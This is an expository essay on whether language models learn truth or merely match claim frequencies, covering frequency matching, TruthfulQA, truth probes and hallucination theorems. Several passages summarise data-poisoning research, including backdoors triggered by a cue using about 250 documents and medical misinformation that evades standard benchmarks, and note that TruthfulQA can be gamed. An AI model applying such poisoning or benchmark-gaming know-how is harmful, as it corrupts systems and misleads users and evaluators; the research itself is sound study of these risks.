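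The choice of mathematics probably matters more than the size of the models. A model can work out a correct solution from rules that hold for thousands of other problems. It can't work out the height of Mount Bartle Frere this way, because 1,611 metres is no easier to predict from the rest of the corpus than 1,622. An advantage that depends on truth being more regular than error may therefore be absent for isolated facts. The outdated height is also the same number wherever it appears, so in that respect it resembles the false rule more than scattered mistakes.

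Krestnikov also tested ordinary text. He took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and made false copies in which every name was swapped consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of both gave the true paragraph the higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs, again about what frequency matching predicts. He also swapped names at random, but there were too many possible false paragraphs to add up their probabilities, and he draws no conclusion from the result.

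### How accurately models learn known probabilities

*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) tested how well models learn the probabilities of sentences, without considering whether the sentences are true. To know the exact probabilities, the researchers trained one model on web text, had it generate a million sentences and trained new models on those. After about five passes through the data, a new model gave the training sentences almost exactly the right probabilities, including the rare ones. It underestimated the probabilities of new sentences generated by the first model, especially the rarest. The models also overestimated the probabilities of garbled sentences. A larger training set reduced the error but did not remove it.

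These results support premise 2 for statements that a model has seen repeatedly. They also suggest that the learned distribution is broader than the corpus, since the model assigns some probability to strings that appear nowhere in it. Krestnikov's small models did the same.

In the 2026 conference paper *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues used an even simpler language, the whole numbers from zero to two million written out in English words. They drew numbers according to a known formula, trained a model with about 6 million parameters on them and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the formula's distribution and the model's. When all numbers were equally likely, training reduced the divergence from 0.228 to 0.004. When the probabilities rose and fell in a cycle of ten numbers, training reduced it from 0.427 to 0.007.

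The model failed on a cycle of three. The divergence went from 0.69 to 0.73, and the model gave about the same probability to numbers at every point in the cycle. The last word of a number, such as "two" in "thirty two", shows its place in a cycle of ten, but no word shows whether the number is divisible by three, and the model had not learned to work it out. So a network can match frequencies only for distinctions it has learned to detect, and it averages over the rest.

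Ranga and colleagues also found that short numbers such as "one" and "ten" systematically got far too much probability, apparently because those words occur inside many longer numbers. They suspect a similar bias in ordinary models, for instance towards "yes" if most questions in the training data have that answer. A wrong answer could then get more probability than its share of the claims merely because the same words are common elsewhere.

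### Share or absolute count

The frequency argument implies that true texts dilute false ones, because it depends on the proportion of claims that are false. A hundred false documents should therefore matter less in a corpus of a billion documents than in one of a million. Some research on deliberate tampering with training data appears to contradict this.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of corrupted documents, which taught the models to produce nonsense whenever a particular cue appeared. Adding 250 documents worked at every model size, but adding 100 did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the required share fell more than twentyfold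 while the required number stayed about the same.

This is compatible with frequency matching, which depends on the share of claims in similar contexts. The clean documents did not contain the cue, so every text that did was corrupted, no matter how much clean text was added. A question about a well-known fact is different, because true and false answers appear in the same context and the number of true answers grows with the corpus. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a fixed number of documents can displace a well-documented fact. The closer parallel is an obscure question on which a few hundred false documents might be the only text the model has seen.

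In a related experiment, the cue made the model switch languages, and continued training on clean text gradually weakened this behaviour. The team did not test whether such behaviour would survive post-training.

However, models sometimes learn almost nothing from thousands of repetitions, so the number of repetitions alone cannot determine what they learn. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters could recall almost none of the facts, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Its recall began to climb when the share rose above about 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on a larger set of biographies, recalled almost none of the facts at a share of 30% and about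 80% of them at 40%.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training fills it with whatever reduces the loss most. Storing a fact that comes up too rarely reduces the loss less than predicting ordinary text better, so the model doesn't store it. Discarding data can therefore help. When the team removed half of a set of biographies, so that the rest came up more often, recall rose from near zero to 37%.

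Gu and colleagues also found that the threshold falls as models grow. The frequency a fact needed was roughly proportional to 1/M^1.15, where M is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. This result probably differs from the one with 250 documents because Souly's models had to learn a single habit, while Gu's models had to store five details about each of hundreds of thousands of people.

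None of the biographies contradicted each other, so applying the result to false claims takes some guesswork. The result suggests that a model may not learn a very rare falsehood at all, rather than repeat it occasionally. This would help only where the true answer is common enough to be learned. Because the threshold falls as models get larger, larger models could learn rare errors along with rare facts.

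Medical misinformation provides a test in which false claims compete with true ones. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to a widely used training corpus and trained models on the result. The technology site TechSpot reports that when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, describes a significantly greater risk of medical harm at that level.

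When 0.001% of the training data was misinformation, 7% of the model's answers were wrong. These figures don't by themselves refute frequency matching, because the two percentages have different bases. According to TechSpot, the study's 60 medical topics appeared in about 4.5% of the corpus's documents, or 0.075% per topic if they were equally common and did not overlap. If all the misinformation concerned one such topic, it would be a little over 1% of the material on it. The 7% also includes mistakes the model would have made anyway, and TechSpot does not give the error rate for a model trained on the unaltered corpus. Without that rate, we can't tell from these figures whether the falsehoods had more influence than their share.

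The altered models did about as well as unaltered ones on five standard medical tests. Such tests cover a wide range of questions, so changing the answers to a few barely affects the total score. A developer who checked only the scores would not have noticed the misinformation.

TechSpot also reports that models trained on more misinformation produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted. Strict frequency matching predicts no change on those subjects, because their shares of true and false claims were the same as before. The models may have learned general features of medical writing as well as the individual false claims.

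## Can a model tell true claims from common ones?

The frequency argument concerns false claims that most texts contradict. But some false claims may be more common than the true ones, such as superstitions, popular misconceptions and outdated figures. A model that gave each answer as often as it appears in the training data would usually get these questions wrong. If models answer them correctly anyway, something besides a claim's frequency in the whole corpus must affect their answers.

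### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because its training text makes that answer likely. The paper contrasts these with errors that the training text doesn't encourage, such as when GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. GPT-3 also answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack, which it probably learned from people who had written the same thing. A larger model fits its training text better, so it should make fewer multiplication errors and produce more imitative falsehoods.

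To test this, the three researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. They tested part of the set on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, and a human participant on 94%. 21% of that model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the human's. The models answered at temperature zero, so random sampling cannot explain their false answers.

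Larger models did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Such empty answers explain part of the small models' advantage, but larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where an empty answer is impossible.

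The researchers had kept questions that the largest GPT-3 got wrong, and this selection could also have produced the trend. That explanation is less likely because the trend appeared in other model families too, and larger models did better on control questions with the same sentence structure but no misconception.

Lin and colleagues did not count how often the training texts made each false claim. The superstition about mirrors may well appear in more texts than a denial of it, but many of those texts are stories, or lists of superstitions that don't present it as true. The test therefore showed that models of the time repeated popular errors, but not that the errors were in the majority or that models repeated them at their claim share.

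### Why TruthfulQA scores now mean less

The trend with size later reversed. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, cite a follow-up in which truthfulness fell with size and then rose again. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, report that the highest scorers were by then often the most capable models. They thought the best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (since replaced by newer models), was probably close to human performance.

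Models without post-training also seemed to improve with size, although Lin, Chua and Evans were unsure whether this would hold under stricter testing. If it does, it counts against any simple link between how common a falsehood is and how often a model repeats it. Larger models fit their training text better, so they should have kept getting worse if that text favoured the misconceptions.

However, high scores are weaker evidence than they look. The questions have been public since 2021, and developers may post-train models to do well on them or on similar questions. Test-takers can also often guess the right answer from the options alone. The blogger TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. One weakness was that several wrong options paraphrased each other, so a test-taker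 could do well by picking the odd one out.

Lin, Chua and Evans responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which they took as a sign that models had not been exploiting the paraphrases. This inference is weak, because a random guess is also more likely to be right with two options than with five or six.

The two-option version has a similar flaw. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A classifier given six surface features of this kind, but not the questions, picked the true answer 68.9% of the time. Removing pairs until these features were almost useless left 476 of the 790. The ranking of 14 models on the remaining pairs was much the same as before, so the flaw seems to affect comparisons between models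 less than it affects their absolute scores.

### Outdated facts

A correction starts as a minority claim, as the revised height of Mount Bartle Frere did. Suppose a corpus contains 900 pages with the old height and 100 with the new one. A model that gave each height as often as the corpus does would be wrong nine times in ten.

Sceptics write against superstitions, but an outdated page is harder to recognize as wrong. It was accurate when it was written and may come from an excellent source, so its style and its other statements may not show that it is out of date. The date is the useful cue. If a model can tell that a text is from 2020, it minimizes its loss by predicting what people wrote that year. But a user's question usually has no date, so the model may draw on texts from every period.

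Some evidence suggests that models do worse on facts that change. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which evaluated truthfulness in languages besides English, found that models handled questions of universal knowledge better than questions whose answers depend on time or context. The second group would also include questions about local customs, so the gap may not be due to outdated answers alone. And GPT-4o nearly always gave the mountain's new height when asked directly, which suggests that a model can learn a new figure even when the old one has been in circulation longer.

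### A vote in which some documents count for more

Since frequency matching holds only within a context, a model need not use one corpus-wide share for every occasion. A simplified way to picture its answer is a vote among the training documents, in which each document has a weight. The weight depends on how relevant the document is to the question and on how far it resembles sources that tend to be accurate:

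support for answer a = Σ relevance(d) × trust(d), summed over the documents d that give a.

With equal weights, the old height has more support, with 900 pages against 100. If each of the new pages is an official map or survey with 20 times the weight of a travel page, the new height gets 2,000 units of support against 900, or about 69% of the total. A claim that appears on a minority of pages can therefore still have the most support.

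The picture of a model taking a weighted vote among documents is speculative and leaves a lot out. A model does not consult a file of its training documents, and it can answer simple arithmetic questions that none of them contain, which a vote could not do. Judging which documents are relevant also takes some understanding of language, so the picture assumes part of what it is meant to explain. No weighting helps when nearly all the documents are wrong. The vote also doesn't include examining the evidence for an answer, although models that write out intermediate reasoning may do so.

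The trust term needs the most explanation, because pretraining text doesn't come with truth labels, though post-training can supply some. Several research groups have asked whether a model could also learn from the text alone which sources to trust.

### Truthful personas

Joshi and colleagues note that a model can predict a text better if it recognises the author. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and a conspiracy site write differently about vaccines. They hypothesise that accurate authors share features, such as a formal style, and that models learn to treat these authors as a group, which the team calls a persona. Under this hypothesis, the model infers from a question which persona is likely to answer it, and continues the text as that persona would.

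Their first test used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and the TruthfulQA questions. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. Alpaca answered only about 39% of the questions truthfully, so always predicting "untruthful" would have been right about 61% of the time. The probe was right up to about 70% of the time, which indicates a real but weak signal.

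Next, they trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. Its truthfulness rose from 39% to 74% as scored by an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% as rated by humans. Training on false answers lowered these scores to 10% and 7%, respectively. A model can't learn about climate from the fact that blood type does not affect personality, so the team concluded that training had switched the model from one persona to another.

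A model could also improve simply by learning to contradict the question. The team notes that "no" is often the right answer to these questions, and the negations counted in *Judging by the Cover* make that worry more serious. On a separate set of misconceptions, the score rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. But training on false answers clearly lowered that score, to 31%, so some general disposition does seem to carry over from one topic to another.

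A third experiment used made-up arithmetic. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. Each equation began with a symbol for its author. Some authors used the true meanings at least 80% of the time and others at most 20%. The researchers then introduced new authors whose equations the model saw for three operators but not for the fourth. The model extended both truthful and untruthful authors' habits to the fourth operator. When the training data had no consistent group of truthful authors, the model did not do this reliably.

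This shows how a model can apply a source's record to a new subject. It does not show a preference for truth, since "true" was an arbitrary label and the model learned to imitate the untruthful group just as readily. Probes could recover both answers from the model's activations, whichever author it was imitating. The result is compatible with frequency matching if the frequency of a claim is measured within each group of authors. A user's chance of getting a true answer then depends on which group the question leads the model to imitate.

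### Sources with a good record

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when sources of different kinds disagree in *Formality is Favored*. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, such as two birthplaces. For each person, five short biographies in one style stated the first set, and five in another style stated the second. They then trained Meta's LLaMA-2-7B further on all the biographies and checked which version of each fact it rated as more probable. Since the counts were equal, a model that relied only on counts would favor each style 50% of the time.

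| Styles in conflict | Facts on which the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for formal sources is moderate, and the measure, like Krestnikov's comparisons of pairs, does not show how much more probable the preferred claim was. Still, the pattern recurred in Chinese models and grew with model size. It also persisted when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel. If the model had only matched the style of the question to documents in the same style, it should have preferred the novels' claims, but it preferred the newspapers' claims for 64.8% of the facts.

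Li and colleagues suspected that the model favours styles that have agreed with the rest of its training text. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers that the model could not have seen before. For some of the people, up to nine further biographies in a neutral style supported the first group's version, and only one supported the second's. For the others, there was only one report from each group. For these people, the model came to favour the group that the neutral biographies had supported more often in the first set. When the two groups had equal support, it favoured neither.

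Hargadon's complaint that a model keeps no record of which sources have lied is therefore too strong. This model discounted a source that had disagreed with other texts, and it applied the discount to people for whom the competing claims appeared equally often. It could also learn the pattern when the sources differed only in whether the volume number of a single invented newspaper was below or above 1,000. That is encouraging for handling outdated facts, because a volume number indicates roughly when an issue was published.

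However, the model learns which sources to favour from how often other texts agree with them, so its preference still depends on counts. When the team made neutral texts agree with the novels nine times in ten, the preference for newspapers reversed. The same process would reduce the weight given to a source that is right where most texts are wrong. The experiments also never let a favoured source be outnumbered on the question tested, so they don't show how many forum posts it takes to outweigh a newspaper. And because they began with a model already trained on much of the web, they show what further training can do more directly than they show what happened in pretraining.

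### Why tracking truth can lower the loss

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) remove style and ask whether a model would still learn to separate true statements from false ones. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to follow a claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

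Their evidence from real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both carry the label 0.044% of the time, but they did so 0.09% of the time, about twice as often. However, this label usually means that the article presents an event as not having happened. An accurate sentence such as "the bridge did not collapse" could receive it, so the clustering may reflect negative reports more than false ones. The hypothesis is plausible on other grounds, since careless authors presumably make more than one mistake, but this figure lends it little support.

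The benefit to a model is easiest to see in the team's artificial data. Each example contains two statements, such as one about the capital of France followed by one about Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ, both are correct. Otherwise, both contain answers picked at random from a long list.

A model that ignores the first statement does best by giving the correct second answer a probability of about ρ and spreading the rest over the list. Compared with a model that knows which case it is in, it loses an extra −ln ρ when the answer is correct and an extra −ln(1 − ρ) when it is random. On average, checking the first statement therefore saves

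−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

The reduction in loss is 0.325 nats if 90% of the examples are correct and 0.056 nats if 99% are. Training therefore rewards the model for working out whether the text so far is true, even though its only objective is to predict the next token.

In the main experiment, 99% of the examples were correct, and a very small network still learned to tell true first statements from false ones, in two stages. Within about 1,000 batches of training, it had memorised the correct answers and gave them with near certainty, even after a false first statement. Its activations began to separate true from false first statements only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, it became less confident of the correct second answer when the first statement was false.

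The network does this by comparing the answer it has stored with the answer in the text. When the two agree, they partly cancel out and leave a shorter vector of activations. A standard component of the network then rescales all vectors to the same length, which magnifies this shorter vector and makes the next prediction sharper. When the answers disagree, the vector is magnified less and the prediction is flatter.

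The team looked for similar behaviour in Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. The correct ending of a third sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear classifier could tell true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy using activations from the model's middle and later layers. When the researchers shifted the activations in the direction of "true", the correct ending tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. The signal therefore affects the output and doesn't merely correlate with truth.

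It is less clear what the signal tracks. In the artificial data, the true answer is by definition the one that occurs most often with its subject, and the false answers are random and scattered, as in Krestnikov's easier case. A network of this kind would treat a misconception as true if most texts repeated it. It could recover a true minority claim only indirectly, from texts that disagree with the majority on this point but are right about everything else. A model could then give the minority answer when it continues such a text, but none of these experiments tested that.

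### Probes for truth and their critics

Many other groups have found directions in a model's activations that separate true from false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues cite Marks and Tegmark for finding that such a direction can shift when statements contain a negation, and Gekhman and colleagues for evidence that researchers can decode factual knowledge from models' internal states. Such a signal would count against frequency matching only if it still separated true from false claims when the false ones were more common.

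Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubt that the early probes detected truth. They trained probes on activations from Meta's LLaMA 30b, using statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were right about 82% of the time on scientific facts, a subject left out of training. On negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe would behave like this if it responded to words that usually go together, regardless of the "doesn't". Adding the original facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

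They also tried a method that needs no labels. It looks for a feature that takes opposite values on a statement and its negation, as truth does. The presence of the word "not" has the same property, and the probes usually detected that instead. The probes' accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

A deeper objection is that better data might not help. Researchers have to train a probe on statements they are sure are true or false, and nearly all the true ones are also widely believed, easy to check and in textbooks. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would therefore score as well as one that detected truth. If a few of the labels repeat popular errors, a probe that detected "commonly believed" might score even better. Researchers could address this by testing probes on well-established truths that most people get wrong, but there are few of these, and TruthfulQA shows how easily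 such a collection acquires other cues that give away the answers.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a model trained only to predict text may do better by keeping track of what is true, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. They consider it an empirical question whether a given model does this.

Probes often classify statements more accurately than the model answers questions, which has encouraged the idea that models "know" the truth but repeat the common error anyway. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using two models that were already old. For GPT-J, the probe's advantage ranged from under one percentage point on one set of questions to over 20 on another. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was unsure, and the probe's confidence was better calibrated. Cases where the probe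 was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare on two of the three sets. The probes had also been trained on many labelled examples. When the team trained GPT-2-XL on similar examples, its own answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the sets.

### When a common association beats a known fact

Recent models sometimes answer wrongly even when they have the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description that fitted both except for one detail. In their example, the choice is between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity, so the correct answer is Fermi. A model may still pick Einstein because texts so often link him with relativity. Error rates ranged from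 2.5% to 37% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. In many of the wrong cases, the model answered correctly when asked separately about the deciding fact.

A second set of 500 questions dealt with everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models advise walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash, because short distances and walking often appear together in texts. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

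Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a mathematical model in which the language model chooses the more frequent association. This result assumes that the rest of the prompt does not help distinguish the two candidates, so it describes a worst case. The questions were also designed to elicit the error, so error rates will be lower in ordinary use.

The frequency argument does not explain these errors, just as it does not explain the false first ascent of Bartle Frere. Hardly anyone has written that one should walk to a car wash, and the model reaches the false answer by combining associations that are each sound. The tenfold difference between Gemini and DeepSeek on the same questions is also hard to attribute to word frequencies, unless their training texts differ far more than seems likely.

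## Why models err on facts seen only once

Kalai and Vempala prove that, for one type of fact, a model that predicts text well will make false statements about matters the corpus leaves out, even if everything in the corpus is true, so a developer could not prevent these errors by removing false text.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and three colleagues describe asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday in May 2025 and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The corpus is very unlikely to have contained three different wrong birthdays for him, so the model probably didn't copy these dates from false statements. More probably, the corpus contained many other people's birthdays but not his.

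### Estimating what a sample has missed

Kalai and Vempala's theorem depends on how much a corpus leaves out. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but they can be estimated with the Good-Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose ten documents each give one person's birthday. Three are about Ann, two about Ben, two about Cleo, and one each about Dev, Eva and Finn. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next document is about someone new is the fraction of documents about people who appear exactly once, which here is 3/10, or 30%.

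To see why, we can remove one of the ten documents at random and treat it as the next to arrive. Its subject is missing from the other nine only if it is about Dev, Eva or Finn, which happens three times in ten. This reasoning works for any number of people, however often each is mentioned, as long as the documents are independent draws from the same source. The estimate is very rough with ten documents, but with a million it is almost certainly within one percentage point of the true value, which statisticians call the missing mass.

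Even a corpus the size of the web can contain many facts that appear only once. Notes of public meetings, for example, are full of details that nobody writes down again. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays about the same as the collection grows, though they did not measure this share in a real corpus. Developers also delete duplicate documents, which makes single appearances more common.

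### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

The theorem is about arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday and where. It makes these assumptions:

- Everything in the corpus is true, and each document contains at most one such fact.
- Far more statements of this kind are false than true.
- The corpus gives no clue about which unseen statements are true, so all of them are equally likely to be.
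- The model generates text without a prompt.

With probability at least 99%, any model trained on n documents then satisfies

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements / number of false ones) − 7/√n.

The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. If this rate is 50% in a million documents, and false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one, the last two terms total 0.7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would then produce a falsehood at least 49% of the time.

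A model is calibrated here if its probabilities match, on average, how often statements occur in real text. Suppose half of all future documents would state facts missing from the training data. A calibrated model must then give about half of its probability to unseen statements. Almost all of these are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that half goes to falsehoods.

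The theorem allows for a model that never errs because it only copies training documents. Such a model assigns no probability to unseen statements, though they would make up half of real text. Its miscalibration is therefore at least 50%, which brings the theorem's lower bound on the error rate down to zero or below.

Under the theorem, a model could reproduce every singleton fact correctly and still err at the singleton rate, because singletons only measure how much is missing from the corpus. Kalai and Vempala describe one that memorises the corpus, spreads the right amount of probability evenly over everything unseen, and errs no more often than the singleton rate. It would be useless in practice, but its existence proves that no substantially higher minimum error rate can hold for all calibrated models.

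The theorem doesn't apply to facts that follow from rules. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 may never appear in the corpus, but a model can learn to compare numbers. The theorem also doesn't explain the invented references to books and articles that early chatbots were notorious for. Publications are usually listed in several places, such as the author's web page and indexes, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suspect that these errors come from the models' limited capacity.

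### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the final version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in *Nature* in April 2026, under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They extend the theorem to prompts, abstentions and other kinds of error by turning the language model into a classifier that judges whether statements are valid.

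Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Half of the classifier's test items come from real text, all of it valid, and the other half are picked at random from E. The classifier calls a statement valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is what each false statement would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over E. Its misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of test items it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The generative error rate, err, is the probability that the language model produces a statement from E. For every language model,

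err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single point. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements with probabilities above 1/|E| and how often those statements occur in real text.

For example, suppose writers mention the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and a corpus contains 1,600 of these mentions, all correct. By chance, about 200 people will be missing from the corpus and about 320 will appear exactly once. The singleton rate is 320/1,600, or 20%, which matches the share of people missing.

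A model trained on this corpus memorises the 800 birthdays it contains and gives each a probability of 1/1,000. It gives each missing person 1/1,000 as well, but has to spread this over 365 dates. Each true date has 364 false rivals, so |V| is 1,000, |E| is 364,000 and the threshold is 1/364,000. The 800 memorised statements are far above it, and the classifier correctly calls them valid. Every date for a missing person has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 make up 20% of real text and therefore 10% of the test. This gives

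- err_iiv = 10%,
- |V|/|E| = 1/364, or about 0.3%,
- δ = 0, since the memorised statements make up 80% of both the model's output and real text.

The bound is 2 × 10% − 0.3% = 19.7%, with a factor of 2 because real text makes up only half of the test. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because it picks a missing person 20% of the time and then gives the wrong date in 364 of 365 cases.

A more capable model would do no better on people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this by treating those birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. Nothing in the training data depends on these dates, so drawing them later makes no difference, and no classifier can do better than a coin toss on them.

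Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should err on at least 20% of birthday facts. The 20% refers to mentions. In the example, 32% of the people are singletons, but they account for only 20% of the mentions. The figure is also approximate, because the full theorem subtracts further terms. With N training examples, it guarantees with 99% probability that

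err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With a hundred million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ equal to zero, this gives 18%. With a million examples it gives less than 8%, and with the 1,600 examples mentioned above, it gives no useful bound.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model generated its high-probability statements too often or too rarely, scaling all their probabilities by a suitable factor and adjusting the rest to match would lower the loss. Training should therefore make that adjustment if the network is flexible enough.

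Adding sentences such as "I don't know" to the corpus would not solve the problem either. If writers admit ignorance in 10% of cases, a model that matches the text produces such sentences in 10% of cases. But writers admit ignorance of facts they don't know, which may not be the facts the model has not learned.

The same method covers models that are too simple for their task. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability. If the two beginnings are equally common, it errs at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

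### Contested claims and missing claims

The frequency argument predicts errors on claims that are disputed in the training texts, while these theorems predict errors on claims that rarely or never appear there.

| Question | What the corpus contains | Error rate under the frequency argument | Error rate under the theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Very many texts, a few of them wrong | The share of texts that are wrong | No minimum |
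| Height of Mount Bartle Frere | Many texts, a good part of them outdated | The share of texts that are outdated | No minimum |
| Birthday of someone no text mentions | Nothing | No prediction | Almost 100% if the model names a date |

Country capitals recur throughout the corpus, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound implies no minimum error rate for them. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get them wrong. The frequency argument predicts a small, steady rate of errors on capitals if some texts call Sydney the capital of Australia, but the theorems do not support that prediction. They assume a corpus without errors, so they cannot show what happens when nine texts out of ten are right. Kalai and colleagues expect false text to raise the error rate further, but they do not calculate by how much.

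The two kinds of error also have different remedies. Deleting every page with the old height of Mount Bartle Frere from the training data would prevent a model from copying that error, but it would not help the model with birthdays that nobody recorded.

Both arguments assume that a model's output follows the distribution of its training text. The theorems need only a weak version of this assumption, since a calibrated model can be wrong about individual statements as long as the averages agree.

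### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* ("monofact" means a singleton fact), Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theorem by controlling how often each fact occurred in the training data. Their simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A generated record counted as a hallucination if the film database did not contain it.

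As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This result is compatible with the theorem. The bound would require a hallucination rate of 100% at the upper end if the models were perfectly calibrated, but it subtracts miscalibration, which grew with the singleton rate.

The researchers then deliberately made the model's calibration worse. They counted the word pairs from 312 of 5,000 film records an extra time, which made the model overconfident about those records. The singleton rate stayed the same, but the hallucination rate fell by half in some cases.

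Miao and Kearns ran a similar experiment with four small, old neural networks, two from Google's T5 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-2 family. They trained these further on invented biographies with details such as birth date, college and employer. Hallucinations were again less frequent when the singleton rate was lower. In one run with T5-small, 28% of the facts were singletons. Two thirds of the way through training, the researchers began repeating 5% of the biographies ten times, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%.

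The effect depended on the type of network. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repetition increased hallucination when it came late in training, reduced it by 8 to 10% when it came at the start, and made little difference when it came at both points. So worse calibration lowers the theoretical minimum rate of hallucination but doesn't guarantee that a model will hallucinate less.

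The 40% reduction would also help users less than it first appears to. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination without specifying whom the model should write about, and repetition presumably helped by steering it towards people whose details it had learned well. A user who asks about a particular person has already set the subject. When the researchers prompted T5-small for specific details, its accuracy stayed about where it had been before the repetition, while the accuracy of a normally trained model kept improving slowly.

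The theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is false in many fields. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption would make it practically impossible for a model to make scientific discoveries, since a discovery is a true statement missing from the training data. In chemistry, for example, some untested formulas are much more plausible than others. If each new formula a model proposes has an even chance of being right, the model makes on average one discovery for every hallucination.

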